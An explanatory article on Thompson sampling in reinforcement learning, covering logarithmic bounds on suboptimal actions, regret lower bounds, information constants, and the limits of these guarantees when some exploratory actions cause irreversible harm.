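# Thompson sampling, logarithmic regret and irreversible mistakes in deployed learning agents

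## Markov decision processes, Thompson sampling and regret

Thompson sampling is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of its environment. It draws one model at random from that distribution, does what would be best if that model were true, and updates the distribution based on what happens. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix among the companies that have used the method. Its applications include internet advertising and recommendation systems.

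### A queue with an unknown arrival rate

The queue example in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Gopalan and Mannor, 2015) can illustrate most of the definitions. Data packets arrive at a buffer that holds up to 50, and at each time step a controller chooses slow or fast service. Slow service costs nothing and clears one waiting packet with probability 0.3, while fast service costs 25 units and clears one with probability 0.8. Every packet in the queue costs 1 unit per step, and every packet served earns 200. The controller knows all of this but does not know how often packets arrive.

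The queue is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The state is the number of packets in the queue, and the actions are slow and fast. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. Suppose a packet arrives with probability 0.6 in each step, one packet is waiting, and the controller chooses slow. The queue then grows to two packets with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 (an arrival and no service), empties with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and stays at one with the remaining 0.46. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on how the queue came to hold one packet.

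A policy specifies an action for every state. Its long-run average reward is the average reward per step if it runs forever, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest such average. In this queue, the optimal policy is a threshold rule that switches from slow to fast service when enough packets are waiting, and the threshold depends on the arrival rate. If packets arrive with probability 0.2 per step, the threshold is seven packets and the policy earns about 38.4 units per step. If they arrive with probability 0.6, the threshold is two packets and the average is about 102.1. A controller that applied the seven-packet rule to the busier queue would earn about 98.2, losing nearly 4 units per step until it learned the arrival rate.

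### One cycle of Thompson sampling

The controller starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate model before any data come in. Suppose there are only two candidates, a quiet model with arrival probability 0.2 and a busy one with 0.6, and the prior gives each a probability of one half. The controller draws one at random. If it draws the quiet model, it computes the optimal policy for a quiet queue, the seven-packet rule, and starts to follow it.

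After each step it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule: it multiplies the probability of each model by the chance which that model gave to what has just happened, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The outcome is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next step. In symbols, for a model θ and a move from state s to state s′ under action a,

new P(θ) ∝ p_θ(s, a, s′) × old P(θ).

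Suppose that the queue begins empty and a packet arrives. This has probability 0.2 under the quiet model and 0.6 under the busy model. Multiplying each by the model's prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.1 and 0.3, so the probability of the busy model rises to 0.75. In the next step, under slow service, the queue grows to two, which has probability 0.14 under the quiet model and 0.42 under the busy one. The probability of the busy model rises to 0.9. Then the queue stays at two, which is a little more likely under the quiet model (0.62 against 0.46), and the probability of the busy model falls to 0.87.

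The controller can follow a drawn policy for several steps before drawing again. In Gopalan and Mannor's version, it keeps updating its probabilities but changes policy only when the queue returns to its starting state, here the empty queue. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) have the agent keep each policy long enough to cover most of the future rewards it gives weight to. Both versions repeat the same cycle of drawing a model, following its optimal policy and updating the probabilities. At the posterior above, the next draw has an 87% chance of picking the busy model.

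Russo and colleagues use a bandit problem to show why an agent should sometimes choose at random instead of always acting on its best estimate. A bandit problem is an MDP with a single state, so an action affects only the immediate reward. In their example, an agent has tried one action 1,000 times with 600 successes, a second 1,000 times with 400 successes, and a third five times with two. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, will choose the first action more or less forever and never find out whether the third is better. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best, which is about 0.82, 0 and 0.18 for the three actions. The agent therefore keeps testing the third action while there is a real chance that it is the best, and wastes almost no trials on the second.

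William R. Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for clinical trials, as a way to choose between two treatments for the next patient while evidence about both was still coming in. The review *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes it as apparently the first adaptive trial design proposed. Researchers mostly ignored it for decades, though several rediscovered it independently, until two influential articles on its strong practical performance revived interest in it.

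The posterior settles faster when the rival models predict more different data. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence per observation that data from one distribution give against another. For a true distribution μ and a rival ν, it is the sum over all outcomes y of μ(y) log(μ(y)/ν(y)). With an empty queue and a true arrival rate of 0.6, the divergence from the quiet model is 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the busy model rises by this amount per observation on average, so about 18 observations will typically bring the odds from even to a thousand to one. Against a rival rate of 0.5, the divergence is only 0.02, and reaching the same odds takes about 340 observations. The divergence also depends on the action. With one packet waiting and slow service, a departure can mask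 an arrival, which reduces the divergence between the busy and quiet models from 0.38 to 0.24.

### Regret and the number of wrong actions

Theorists have two main ways to measure how badly an agent does while it learns. Regret is the reward the agent forgoes up to time T compared with a stated reference policy. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) uses the standard form for an agent that runs without resets, which is T times the optimal long-run average reward minus the reward the agent has collected. The suboptimal-action count is a cruder measure. It is the number of time steps at which the agent's action differs from the one the optimal policy would take in the agent's current state, however the agent got there.

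The two can come apart. Take the busy queue, where the optimal policy serves fast from two packets upward, and let the controller choose slow once:

- With 2 packets waiting: one suboptimal action, about 0.8 units of regret.
- With 40 packets waiting: one suboptimal action, about 96 units of regret.

The count is identical, but the loss differs by a factor of more than a hundred. In both cases slow service lowers the expected reward of that one step by 75 units, because it clears half a packet less on average, worth 100, and saves 25. In the short queue the controller soon serves the packet it left behind and earns nearly all of the 75 back. In the long queue the extra packet goes on costing money until the whole backlog has drained, and it ends up costing more than it earns, so the loss grows from 75 to 96. Boone proves that in MDPs where some policy leads from every state to every other,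 a condition the queue meets, the expected regret equals the expected sum of the gaps of the actions taken, up to an error that stays bounded as T grows. An action's gap is the total drop in immediate and future reward if the agent takes that action once and behaves optimally afterwards. Getting from a count to a regret therefore requires a limit on how large a single gap can be.

The two measures can also differ because of luck. A controller that never takes a wrong action can still collect less than the average reward if few packets happen to arrive. This is partly why Gopalan and Mannor's bound on regret in actual reward grows roughly with the square root of T, even though they prove that, under certain conditions, the number of suboptimal actions grows with log T.

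The differences between these rates are enormous over a long deployment. Linear growth means that the agent never improves: it goes on losing the same amount per step. The other two look like this (logarithms are natural):

| Time steps T | log T | √T |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 31,623 |

In an example from Leike and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. It takes the bad action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The number of mistakes grows logarithmically, reaching 20 by step one million and 30 by step one billion, so mistakes become rarer but never stop.

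A logarithmic bound has the form B + C log T, where B and C depend on the problem but do not grow with time. They can still be large. If C is 1,000, the second term alone allows nearly 14,000 wrong actions in a million steps. This dependence on the problem is also why the literature contains both square-root and logarithmic rates. A good algorithm achieves logarithmic regret on any fixed bandit. But for any given T, some bandits have actions so nearly equal that the large constant outweighs the slow growth of the logarithm, and a guarantee that covers the worst of these bandits grows with √T.

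### Learning by trying when some actions are final

The methods above treat each mistake as a loss to add to a total and keep small. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is the historical reference for what this approach can leave out, a problem it calls safe exploration. Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on current information but teach the agent something. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost life, but in the physical world a badly chosen action may destroy the agent, as when a robot helicopter flies into the ground, or leave it in a state it cannot get out of.

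For the helicopter, engineers can write a rule that overrides the learned policy whenever the ground is too close. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could write enough of them for an agent that runs a power grid. They also noted that common exploration methods, which pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, have no means of avoiding danger. An agent that explores by following one coherent policy for a long time, they added, may do more harm than one that occasionally acts at random, because a sustained bad plan can cause more damage than a single bad action. This concern applies to Thompson sampling in particular, since the controller that draws the wrong model follows that model's policy until the queue empties.

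Suppose the controller had a third setting, which might double the service speed or might permanently burn out the hardware. If nothing the controller has seen under slow and fast service helps predict which will happen, it can find out only by trying the setting. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the fundamental obstacle for the field as learning which actions are catastrophic without taking them. They point out that nearly all of the theory of sequential decisions avoids this problem by assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error. Under that assumption it is reasonable to try everything, since later gains will make up for early losses, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

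An irreversible mistake is an action that causes a loss the agent cannot make up for later. In Thompson's own setting, assigning a patient to the worse treatment gives the trial information that improves the choice for the next patient, but the first patient may never recover. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, accept poor performance while an agent learns but require it to stay safe throughout, as does most current work on safe exploration.

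A logarithmic bound is a strong guarantee about performance during learning. It allows about 14 times C wrong actions in a million steps, plus a constant, but it doesn't specify which actions those are. This hardly matters for a queue, but one wrong action might be enough to crash a machine. Does a proof that wrong actions become logarithmically rare put any limit on the irreversible ones, and what would have to be true of the environment for it to do so?

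## The logarithmic bound on suboptimal actions

Gopalan and Mannor proved the logarithmic bound for parameterized MDPs, in which a few unknown quantities determine all the transition probabilities. In the queue, a single unknown arrival rate determines the transitions in all 51 states, so the controller also learns about a full queue when a packet arrives at an empty one. The agent knows the reward function and has to learn only the transitions. To Gopalan and Mannor's knowledge, this was the first logarithmic bound for Thompson sampling in MDPs that did not need a prior of a special mathematical form.

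### The algorithm

The algorithm divides the usual cycle of drawing, acting and updating into epochs. Each epoch begins in a fixed start state, where the agent draws one model. It then follows the policy with the highest long-run average reward in that model until it returns to the start state and the epoch ends.

Each stretch between two returns under the same policy to the start state is an independent repetition of the same experiment, so standard results about sums of independent quantities apply.

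The drawback is that the agent cannot drop a bad policy partway through an epoch. In the busy queue, packets arrive with probability 0.6. Under the correct two-packet rule, the queue returns to empty about every 17 steps on average. Under the seven-packet rule, it takes about 9,200 steps, because slow service clears packets more slowly than they arrive and the queue hovers around seven. A controller that draws the quiet model by mistake therefore keeps the wrong policy for about 9,200 steps on average and takes about 3,700 wrong actions, even though its data would typically favour the busy model by a thousand to one after about 30 steps.

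### Five assumptions

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. Whichever model the agent might draw, following that model's optimal policy in the real environment leads back to the start state with certainty. This recurrence assumption bears most directly on irreversible mistakes, since an agent that could not get back would never finish its epoch.
2. For every transition, the probability under the true model and the probability under any candidate model differ by at most a fixed factor. A candidate may therefore not exclude anything that can really happen, or allow anything that cannot.
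3. The true model has only one optimal policy.
4. As long as the observed transition frequencies stay close to their long-run values, the agent's chance of drawing a model with the right policy stays above some fixed positive number, p*.
5. The prior contains a grain of truth. Consider all the models that k epochs of data could barely tell apart from the true one. Their combined prior probability may shrink as k grows, but no faster than a power of k.

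Gopalan and Mannor call the second assumption primarily technical and make the third only to simplify the exposition. But the second is more restrictive when some actions are irreversible. The hypothetical third setting, for example, might double the service speed or burn out the hardware. If burnout has zero probability under one candidate model and positive probability under another, the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite or zero, and the assumption fails whichever model is true.

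The fourth and fifth assumptions are hard to check directly, so Gopalan and Mannor show that they hold in two cases. Theorem 3 shows this for a finite list of candidate models, provided that the first three assumptions hold and the list includes the true model with a positive prior probability. Theorem 4 covers a continuous prior in a small example with two states and two actions. The agent earns more in one state than in the other, and the four unknowns are the probabilities of switching from each state under each action. The prior is uniform, except that it leaves out probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which would violate the second assumption.

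### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 bounds the suboptimal-action count. Write c* for the optimal policy, S_t for the state at time t and A_t for the action that the agent takes there. Under the five assumptions there is a time T0 such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all T ≥ T0,

number of steps t ≤ T with A_t ≠ c*(S_t) ≤ B + C log T.

Gopalan and Mannor obtain C, the information constant, by solving an optimization problem built from KL divergences.

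The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with finitely many models and with data that match their long-run averages exactly. The posterior probability of a model θ is then proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(−Σ_c V_c D_c(θ)),

where V_c is the number of steps that the agent has spent following policy c, and D_c(θ) is the average evidence per step against θ that policy c produces. This D_c is a KL divergence averaged over states, with each state weighted by how often policy c visits it.

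The formula implies that the true model's weight stays at its prior value, because on average no evidence builds up against it, while the weights of the other models shrink. An agent that gives the true model a prior probability of 10% will therefore keep drawing it in at least a tenth of all epochs. With real data, the true model's probability can fall below its prior. If the busy model is true but no packet arrives in the first step, its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The full proof therefore needs the fourth assumption, which keeps such dips from reaching zero.

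A model effectively drops out once its posterior probability is below 1/T, because an agent that draws it with a probability of less than 1/T at each step will draw it less than once, on average, in T steps. This threshold is used only in the analysis, since the agent does not know T and never formally discards a model.

Many wrong models predict different data from the true model even when the agent acts optimally. The agent follows the optimal policy in at least a fixed share of epochs, so the evidence against these models grows in proportion to time and their posterior probability falls exponentially. With high probability, the agent samples them only a bounded number of times, however long it runs. If the list of possible arrival rates is finite, every wrong model of the queue can be ruled out this way, because the controller observes packet arrivals under every policy. The number of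 wrong actions then stays bounded rather than growing logarithmically.

The logarithm comes from models called confusing models, which have a different optimal policy from the true model but predict exactly the same data as long as the agent behaves optimally. Suppose the controller has an extra service speed that succeeds too rarely to be worth using, and one candidate model gives it a high success rate. Using slow or fast service gives the controller no evidence about the extra speed, so it can collect evidence against the mistaken model only by drawing that model and using the extra speed, which is a wrong action.

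If each step under the mistaken policy yields 0.1 units of evidence on average, and the two models start level, about 138 such steps will push the mistaken model's probability below one in a million, and about 207 will push it below one in a billion. The count grows with log T because a longer run requires stronger evidence, and evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale.

Other algorithms have the same limit. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, study MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They prove that an algorithm that does well in every environment of a class must have an expected regret of at least about K log T in each of them, where K depends on the environment. The bound requires the algorithm to do well in every environment, because an agent that always follows one policy has no regret in an environment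 where that policy is optimal.

*Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that wherever confusing models exist, any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T will, with probability 1, keep taking suboptimal actions forever in any given run. If an agent must never take a certain action, something other than time therefore has to rule that action out.

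### What B, δ and T0 depend on

B depends on δ, the true environment and the prior. Gopalan and Mannor never compute it, but their proof shows what contributes to it. One part counts the epochs in which the agent draws models that data from the optimal policy would show to be wrong. This part is at most the number of candidate policies divided by δ, times a constant whose value the proof does not give. Another part counts draws of confusing models once the evidence is against them. With a finite list of models, this part is at most roughly the number of candidate policies divided by both δ and the prior probability of the true model. The proof then converts epochs into time steps using each policy's average return time, so figures like the queue's 9,200 steps enter B.

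Both parts grow in proportion to 1/δ, so raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies them by 50. The analyst chooses δ, which sets the share of runs that the guarantee may leave out but doesn't affect how the agent behaves. In the runs it leaves out, Theorem 1 sets no limit on the number of wrong actions.

T0 is no easier to determine. The theorem presents it as a function of ε, a small tolerance in the formula for C. But in the proof, log T must also exceed roughly the number of candidate policies divided by the smallest KL divergence between a confusing model and the true one under the confusing model's own policy. With ten policies and a smallest divergence of 0.1, log T must exceed about 100, so T must exceed about 10^43 steps. Further conditions involve δ.

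These numbers describe when the proof works, and the algorithm may do well much earlier. But a designer cannot calculate B or T0 before deployment, because both depend on the environment the agent has yet to learn. Theorem 1 therefore gives the growth rate of the number of wrong actions, but a designer cannot use it to predict whether an agent will take ten or ten thousand in its first month.

### Why regret grows faster than the count

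Theorem 2, the square-root bound on regret in actual reward, needs the same assumptions as Theorem 1. To prove it, Gopalan and Mannor split the regret into two parts. One part comes from epochs with a wrong policy. Each step in these epochs adds at most twice the largest possible reward to the regret, and there are at most B + C log T such steps, so this part is still logarithmic. It is easy to bound because every wrong epoch ends in the start state, so the agent begins the next one no worse off.

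Revenue varies by chance even in epochs when the agent follows the optimal policy and makes no mistakes. A million steps of the busy queue bring 600,000 packets, give or take about 490. Each packet is worth 200 units, so revenue typically varies by about 98,000 units in either direction. By comparison, choosing slow service 100 times with 40 packets waiting would cost about 9,600 units. The chance variation grows with the square root of time and soon far exceeds the losses from mistakes.

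A controller that knew the arrival rate from the start would have the same variation in its rewards. Boone and Maillard point out that regret in general includes noise that no learner can control, which is why many researchers use variants that remove some or all of it. The square root in Theorem 2 is therefore not evidence that the agent makes more mistakes than Theorem 1 allows.

### The queue simulation

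Gopalan and Mannor tested the algorithm on a harder version of the queue. It has the same 51 states, two service speeds and rewards, but the arrival probability depends on how many packets are waiting, following a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 0.95. The agent is given the general shape of the curve but not its width or where it peaks. Its prior is uniform over a grid of 19 peak positions and 10 widths, or 190 candidate models.

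Gopalan and Mannor compared Thompson sampling with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that keeps a confidence interval for each transition probability and acts as if the most favourable model within all the intervals were true. They ran both algorithms for between ten and a million steps, with 1,000 runs, and tried several confidence levels for UCRL2. They measured regret against the optimal policy, which earns about 96.4 units per step. Thompson sampling had much lower regret than UCRL2, and its advantage grew with the length of the run.

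The comparison gives Thompson sampling an advantage, because its prior contains the formula for the arrival curve and leaves only two numbers to learn. UCRL2 has to estimate the transitions separately for every state and action, and Gopalan and Mannor suspect that this explains much of the difference. But posterior sampling also clearly outperformed UCRL2 on several example MDPs in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013).

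In the published settings, the true width is 0.3 of the state space, but the grid contains only multiples of 0.2, from 0.2 to 2.0. If these figures are correct, the prior gave the true model zero probability, and Theorem 3 does not cover the experiment. The good results would then suggest that a nearby model can be good enough, at least in a queue where neighbouring models recommend similar policies.

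The simulation is also a weak test of safety. Gopalan and Mannor report the average regret and the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles. That range leaves out the worst fifth of the runs, so a disaster in one run out of a hundred would affect only the average. And no action in this queue can do irreversible damage.

### One fixed environment or an average over many

Theorem 1 is a frequentist guarantee, so it applies to any fixed environment as long as the assumptions hold. The algorithm uses a prior, but the real environment does not have to be a typical draw from it.

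Most of the theory on Thompson sampling in MDPs instead bounds Bayesian regret, the regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior. Osband and colleagues proved one of the first such bounds. Their agent acts in episodes of fixed length τ. Each episode starts from a freshly drawn state, and the agent draws a new model before acting. With S states and A actions, its Bayesian regret up to time T is at most of the order of τS√(AT log(SAT)), for any prior.

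The proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the true model and the drawn model have the same probability distribution. The best attainable reward is therefore the same in both models on average. The agent can compute this reward for the drawn model, so the proof avoids working with the unknown optimal policy. The remaining difference is between what the chosen policy would earn in the drawn model and what it earns in reality, and this shrinks as data come in.

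Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so it can be low even when regret in one environment is very high. Suppose a prior gives 99.9% of its probability to ordinary environments and 0.1% to one in which the agent does very badly. A Bayesian regret of 10 units is compatible with a regret of 10,000 units in the bad environment, and users bear that larger regret if the bad environment is the real one. Regret in a particular environment can be as large as the Bayesian regret divided by the prior probability of that environment. Osband and colleagues note that their bound carries over to any single MDP with positive prior probability. Under a continuous prior, each individual MDP has probability zero, so the division gives no limit.

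Theorem 1 also depends on the prior, since B grows as the prior probability of the true model falls. But it explicitly covers the unlikely environment, with the same logarithmic rate.

### The state of the theory in 2025 and 2026

The theory of Bayesian regret is now close to complete for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) reduced the regret bound's dependence on the number of states from S to √S, but only for priors under which the transition probabilities of different states and actions are independent. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) then proved that, for every prior, unmodified Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret of order √(SAH³K) over K episodes of H steps each, up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term, where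 A is the number of actions. No algorithm can achieve a better rate across all priors.

The main obstacle was that the agent takes both its transition probabilities and its estimates of future reward from the same drawn model, so errors in the two are linked. Goo and Hong separate these errors by comparing both the drawn model and the true model with the observed transition frequencies. They do not need a separate grain-of-truth assumption, because Bayesian regret already assumes that the environment comes from the prior.

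Much less is settled for a fixed environment. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet proved a worst-case frequentist bound for unmodified posterior sampling in episodic MDPs. Such a bound would cover every MDP of a given size with a single formula, which Theorem 1 does not do because its constants vary with the environment and can be arbitrarily large. Worst-case bounds do exist for modified algorithms. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) gives one for an algorithm that is similar to UCRL2 but randomized with posterior sampling, and that works without resets in MDPs where every state is reachable from every other.

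Boone and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for their own variant of Thompson sampling. In each episode the agent draws a model and compares its optimal policy with the one that looks best on the data so far. If both are optimal according to the data, the agent follows the second. If not, it treats the disagreement as a sign that it needs more information and runs a fixed exploration policy for the whole episode. The number of exploratory episodes grows with log K, and the expected number of other episodes with a wrong policy is finite. Their bound on that finite number grows exponentially with the number of states, so this logarithmic bound also has a potentially enormous constant.

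The variant would be a poor choice where some actions cannot be undone. The theorem requires an exploration policy that has a positive chance of taking every available action in every reachable state, so by design the agent may take a dangerous action. This does not undermine the proof because the environment resets after each episode.

Researchers have also extended the theory to continuous states, as in robotics. Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025) describe the theoretical foundations of Thompson sampling in reinforcement learning as still limited. In *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, they use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, as the prior for both rewards and transitions. Their regret bound grows with the square root of the number of steps multiplied by a measure of the model's complexity.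 The analysis assumes that the value of a state changes smoothly, so it doesn't cover a cliff edge, where a small change of position causes a sudden loss. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) gives regret bounds that grow more slowly than time even when the state space is unbounded.

The episodic results assume that the agent starts afresh after a fixed number of steps, which erases whatever it did to its environment. A deployed agent often has no such reset. *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (Ouyang, Gagrani and colleagues, 2017) develops a version of Thompson sampling that runs continuously, but it assumes a weakly communicating MDP, in which the agent can always travel between any two states that it can keep visiting in the long run. Gopalan and Mannor also do without resets, relying instead on a guaranteed return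 to the start state.

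## How much evidence learning requires

The information constant C is the number of wrong steps that the logarithmic bound allows per unit of log T. Its size depends on how quickly the agent's actions produce evidence against the models that would mislead it.

### Evidence per step under a policy

The quantity D_c(θ) in the proof of Theorem 1, the average evidence per step against a rival model θ under policy c, is what Gopalan and Mannor call the marginal KL divergence. In full, it is

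D_c(θ) = Σ_s π_c(s) × KL(p_true(s, c(s)) ‖ p_θ(s, c(s))).

Here c(s) is the action policy c takes in state s, and π_c(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s if it follows c in the real environment.

Under the correct two-packet rule, the busy queue is empty 6% of the time, holds one packet 30% of the time and holds two or more 64% of the time. A step in these states yields on average 0.38, 0.24 and 0.22 units of evidence against the quiet model, respectively. The average weighted by time in each state, which is the marginal KL divergence, is 0.24.

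An agent that rarely visits a state collects almost no evidence about it, even if its model of that state is badly wrong. Under the two-packet rule, the buffer almost never fills. If the arrival rate differed from state to state, with no formula connecting the states, a controller following this rule would learn almost nothing about a full queue.

### Rivals that the optimal policy refutes

The number of wrong actions stays bounded when, as in the queue, following the optimal policy produces data that rule out every model in which a different policy is optimal. Panaganti and Kalathil (2020), in *Bounded Regret for Finitely Parameterized Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove this for bandits with a finite list of possible models. One application they suggest is recommending items to a new user when the types of user and their preferences are known, but the new user's type is not.

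Suppose there are two types of user. Science readers click on 60% of the science books they see and 20% of the fiction, and fiction readers do the reverse. If the new user is a science reader, the right action is to recommend science books, and the user's clicks on them soon rule out the other type, so the number of wrong recommendations stays bounded.

Suppose we add a third type, which clicks on 60% of science books and 80% of fiction. This type is a confusing model because the system can tell it from a science reader only by recommending fiction, which is a mistake for this user. Each fiction recommendation yields about 0.83 units of evidence, so the system needs about 17 of them over a million steps and 25 over a billion.

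Panaganti and Kalathil's algorithm has bounded regret in the first case and logarithmic regret in the second, and the designer does not have to know in advance which case applies. *A Unified Approach to Translate Classical Bandit Algorithms* (2018) finds a similar distinction for a variant of Thompson sampling, whose regret also stays bounded if the average reward of the best action is enough to identify the model.

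### The elimination game

For cases where confusing models exist, Gopalan and Mannor describe the calculation of C as a game that starts with a tally of zero steps for each suboptimal policy.

1. Let the tallies grow in any order. Each step under policy c adds D_c(θ) to the evidence against every rival model θ.
2. When the evidence against every confusing model that recommends a certain policy has reached about log T, eliminate that policy and freeze its tally.
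3. Continue until no suboptimal policy is left.

C log T is the largest number of steps under suboptimal policies that any order of play can produce. The game uses the worst order because the agent's random draws determine which policies it tries first.

Take two suboptimal policies, A and B, and two confusing models, one recommending A and the other B. Each step under the policy that a model recommends yields 0.1 units of evidence against that model. The total then depends on how much the same step reveals about the other model. For T = 1,000,000, where log T is 13.8:

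| Evidence per step against the other model | Largest total in the game | Smallest total that refutes both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 276 | 276 |
| 0.05 | 207 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 138 | 138 |

In the middle row, the worst order is to play A alone until it drops out after 138 steps. By then, the agent has half the evidence it needs against the other model, and it gets the rest from another 69 steps of B, for a total of 207. Dividing the steps evenly between A and B would refute both models after 184 steps.

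The threshold of log T applies to a finite list of models. Under a continuous prior, ruling out rival models takes more evidence, because the prior probability close to the true model can shrink as a power of the number of epochs. If that power is a, the threshold rises to (1 + a) log T. In the two-state example of Theorem 4, a is 1, which doubles C.

### What shared parameters save

Theorem 5 generalizes the pattern in the table. Suppose there are N candidate policies. Suppose also that, for every confusing model, at least L suboptimal policies yield Δ or more units of evidence per step against it, including the policy that the model recommends. Then, up to a factor close to 1,

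C ≤ 2(1 + a)(N − L)/Δ.

If a model can be refuted only by running the policy it recommends, L is 1 and the agent may incur regret separately for each of the N − 1 suboptimal policies. If every suboptimal policy provides evidence against every confusing model, L is N − 1 and the bound does not depend on the number of policies.

Gopalan and Mannor illustrate this with a queue that has one unknown arrival rate. A queue that holds up to M packets may have about M candidate threshold rules, but their bound on C does not grow with M. It depends on the distance between the true arrival rate and the nearest rate at which a different rule is best. An algorithm that treated the rules as unrelated options could need about M times as many wrong steps.

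At the other extreme, the transition probabilities of different states and actions are unrelated. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows that in this case, for MDPs in which the agent keeps visiting every state whatever it does, the smallest possible constant is a sum with one term for each suboptimal action in each state. A term is zero if no model in the class makes that action optimal. An agent that cannot generalize therefore has to try each suboptimal action in each state about (log T)/D times, where D is the relevant divergence, unless its assumptions already rule out that the action is optimal.

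### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved the bandit version of the lower bound that Boone and Maillard later extended to MDPs. Lai and Robbins described the problem in terms of slot machines but thought clinical trials "a more worthy setting", with several treatments of unknown efficacy and a long sequence of patients. Their theorem covers every rule whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the true effects of the treatments. For large T, such a rule must give each inferior treatment to at least about

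log T / KL(inferior ‖ best)

patients on average, where the divergence compares the outcomes of the inferior treatment with those of the best one.

A rule that drops treatments too easily will sometimes drop the best one. Suppose a rule permanently drops a treatment once the data favour its being inferior by a thousand to one. If the treatment is in fact the best, data this misleading can still occur in as many as one trial in a thousand. With a million patients, the mistake leads to nearly a million wrong assignments, so the average number of wrong assignments it causes per trial can be as high as 1,000. At odds of a million to one, this falls to about one. To keep the average from growing with the number of patients, T, the rule has to collect about log T units of evidence before it drops a treatment, and that evidence comes from patients who receive the inferior treatment.

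Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that match their bound. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2023) name Thompson sampling among the algorithms that match it for standard families of reward distributions.

Four years later, Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam (1989), in *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled Markov chains*, proved a lower bound for MDPs with a finite list of candidate models and gave an algorithm that attains it. Their *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled i.i.d. processes* (1989) treats the case without states. The agent can gather evidence with any mix of suboptimal actions. Each mix has a ratio, which is the reward lost per step divided by the evidence gained per step against the rival that is hardest to refute. The regret must be at least about log T times the lowest such ratio.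 If every wrong step loses the same reward, this gives the last column of the table above. In the middle row, an ideal learner would make 184 mistakes, while the limit for Thompson sampling in the game is 207.

In an MDP the agent also has to travel to collect evidence. In an example from Boone and Maillard, the agent can go round an inner circle of five states, with an average reward of 2 per step, or an outer circle of five, with an average of 1. In a confusing model, the outer circle's average is 2.1. Rewards vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If the confusing model adds the same 1.1 to every outer step, each such step yields about 0.6 units of evidence, and the agent needs 23 outer steps in a million, or between four and five laps. It cannot just repeat the most informative step, because each step leads on to the next, so the lower bound has to count whole routes. Boone and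 Maillard prove that computing the resulting constant is NP-hard in general, even for someone who knows the environment completely.

All these bounds describe very long runs, and Balsubramani finds that they overstate the evidence an agent needs in runs of practical length. In a test on movie ratings, IMED, an algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run, had gathered only 42% to 77% of log T in evidence against each inferior option after 20,000 steps. UCB1, a simpler optimistic algorithm, had gathered 2.9 to 4.7 times log T.

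### The price of learning an accident rate

The formula of Lai and Robbins gives a sense of scale. For a million steps, an agent needs about 13.8 units of evidence, and the number of trials depends on what it has to tell apart:

| True rate | Rate in the rival model | Evidence per trial | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 27 |
| Success 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 677 |
| Accident 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014 | about 9,800 |

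The last row might describe a delivery robot that can take a shortcut through a car park. It hits something on one shortcut in 1,000, but in one of its candidate models the rate is one in 10,000. Over about 9,800 shortcuts, the robot will have roughly ten collisions.

The evidence against the rival model comes from collisions. Each collision is ten times as likely under the true model as under the rival, so it adds log 10, or 2.3 units, of evidence against the rival. Each trip without a collision is slightly more likely under the rival and subtracts 0.0009 units. Ten collisions add about 23 units, and the thousands of safe trips between them subtract about 9. Even if the collisions came one after another, it would take six to move the odds from even to a million to one against the rival.

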